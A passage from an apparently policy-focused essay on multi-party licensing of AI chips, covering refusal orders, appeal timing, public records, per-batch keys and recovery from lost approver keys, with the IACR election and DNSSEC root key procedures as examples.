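The rules could require an approver that refuses to explain in writing which chips it is refusing, why, and what would make it sign again. This would take hours rather than weeks, so it would be practical even in an emergency. A small panel could examine any secret evidence. Written reasons would make it harder for a government to justify a refusal as a safety measure and later use it to bargain over trade, though they would not stop a determined one.

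The agreement could also make a refusal order lapse after, say, 30 days unless the approvers voted to renew it. Time limits are a sensible check on emergency powers, but they don't suit licensing well because a stopped chip stays off until enough approvers sign a new license. If all five approvers must sign, one could ignore the time limit and keep every chip off. If only three must sign, any three that respected the limit could restart the chips.

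An appeal might be decided too late to help. If an appeal took ten days, a refusal of 90-day licenses would have stopped about 11 percent of chips by the decision, assuming no spares and evenly spread renewal dates. With one-day licenses, all the chips would have been off for at least nine days. An appeals panel could have its own key to keep a hospital's chips running while it considered the case. Since a thief could misuse that key too, chips should accept the panel's licenses only for short periods and only a few times a year.

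Public records would make quiet abuse harder. An approver might answer some countries' requests late without ever announcing a refusal. The scheme could record when each request arrived and give approvers a deadline to sign or explain why not, with silence counting as a refusal. To avoid revealing how many chips a company was running, it could publish totals for each country and show individual entries only to auditors.

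Petrie proposes separate keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. If thieves stole the keys for one of five equal batches, they could unlock at most a fifth of the chips. Giving each region its own keys would also limit the damage, but dividing keys by batch would be better. Petrie's embedded design fixes the public keys in the chip's circuits at the factory, so a chip sold from Europe to India would still need European licenses. A region that controlled its own keys could also exempt itself from a global pause.

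### What if approvers lose their keys?

A higher quorum makes licenses harder to forge, but it also raises the risk of permanently losing the ability to issue them. With five approvers and no backup keys, a quorum of three fails permanently if three keys are destroyed, and a quorum of five fails permanently if one key is destroyed.

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun its own election because a trustee lost part of the key for decrypting the votes. Each of three trustees held one part, and all three parts were necessary, so nobody could read the result (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association had considered collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out, according to Heise's *WTF*. For the new election it required only two of the three parts, which meant that two trustees could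 now collude.

The association could rerun its election, but the owner of a chip with fixed public keys would have no such remedy. The backups that Petrie recommends would reduce this risk, but each backup could also be stolen. Petrie would protect them with secure hardware and strict physical access controls, and nobody should be able to restore a key alone.

The domain name system offers a model. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate instructions for missing officers, a compromised key and a lost key. Recovering certain master material takes five of seven recovery officers, compared with three of seven for normal use, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. A licensing scheme could require three of five approvers for ordinary renewals and four of five to restore a key. Approvers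 should rehearse a recovery before they need one, and existing licenses should last longer than a recovery takes.

With Petrie's firmware design, a chipmaker could replace lost keys by releasing an update with new ones. But a company that could do this alone could also release an update that removed the license check, whatever the approvers had decided. To prevent this, chips would have to require the approvers' signatures on firmware as well as on licenses. An urgent security fix would then have to wait for several governments to approve it.
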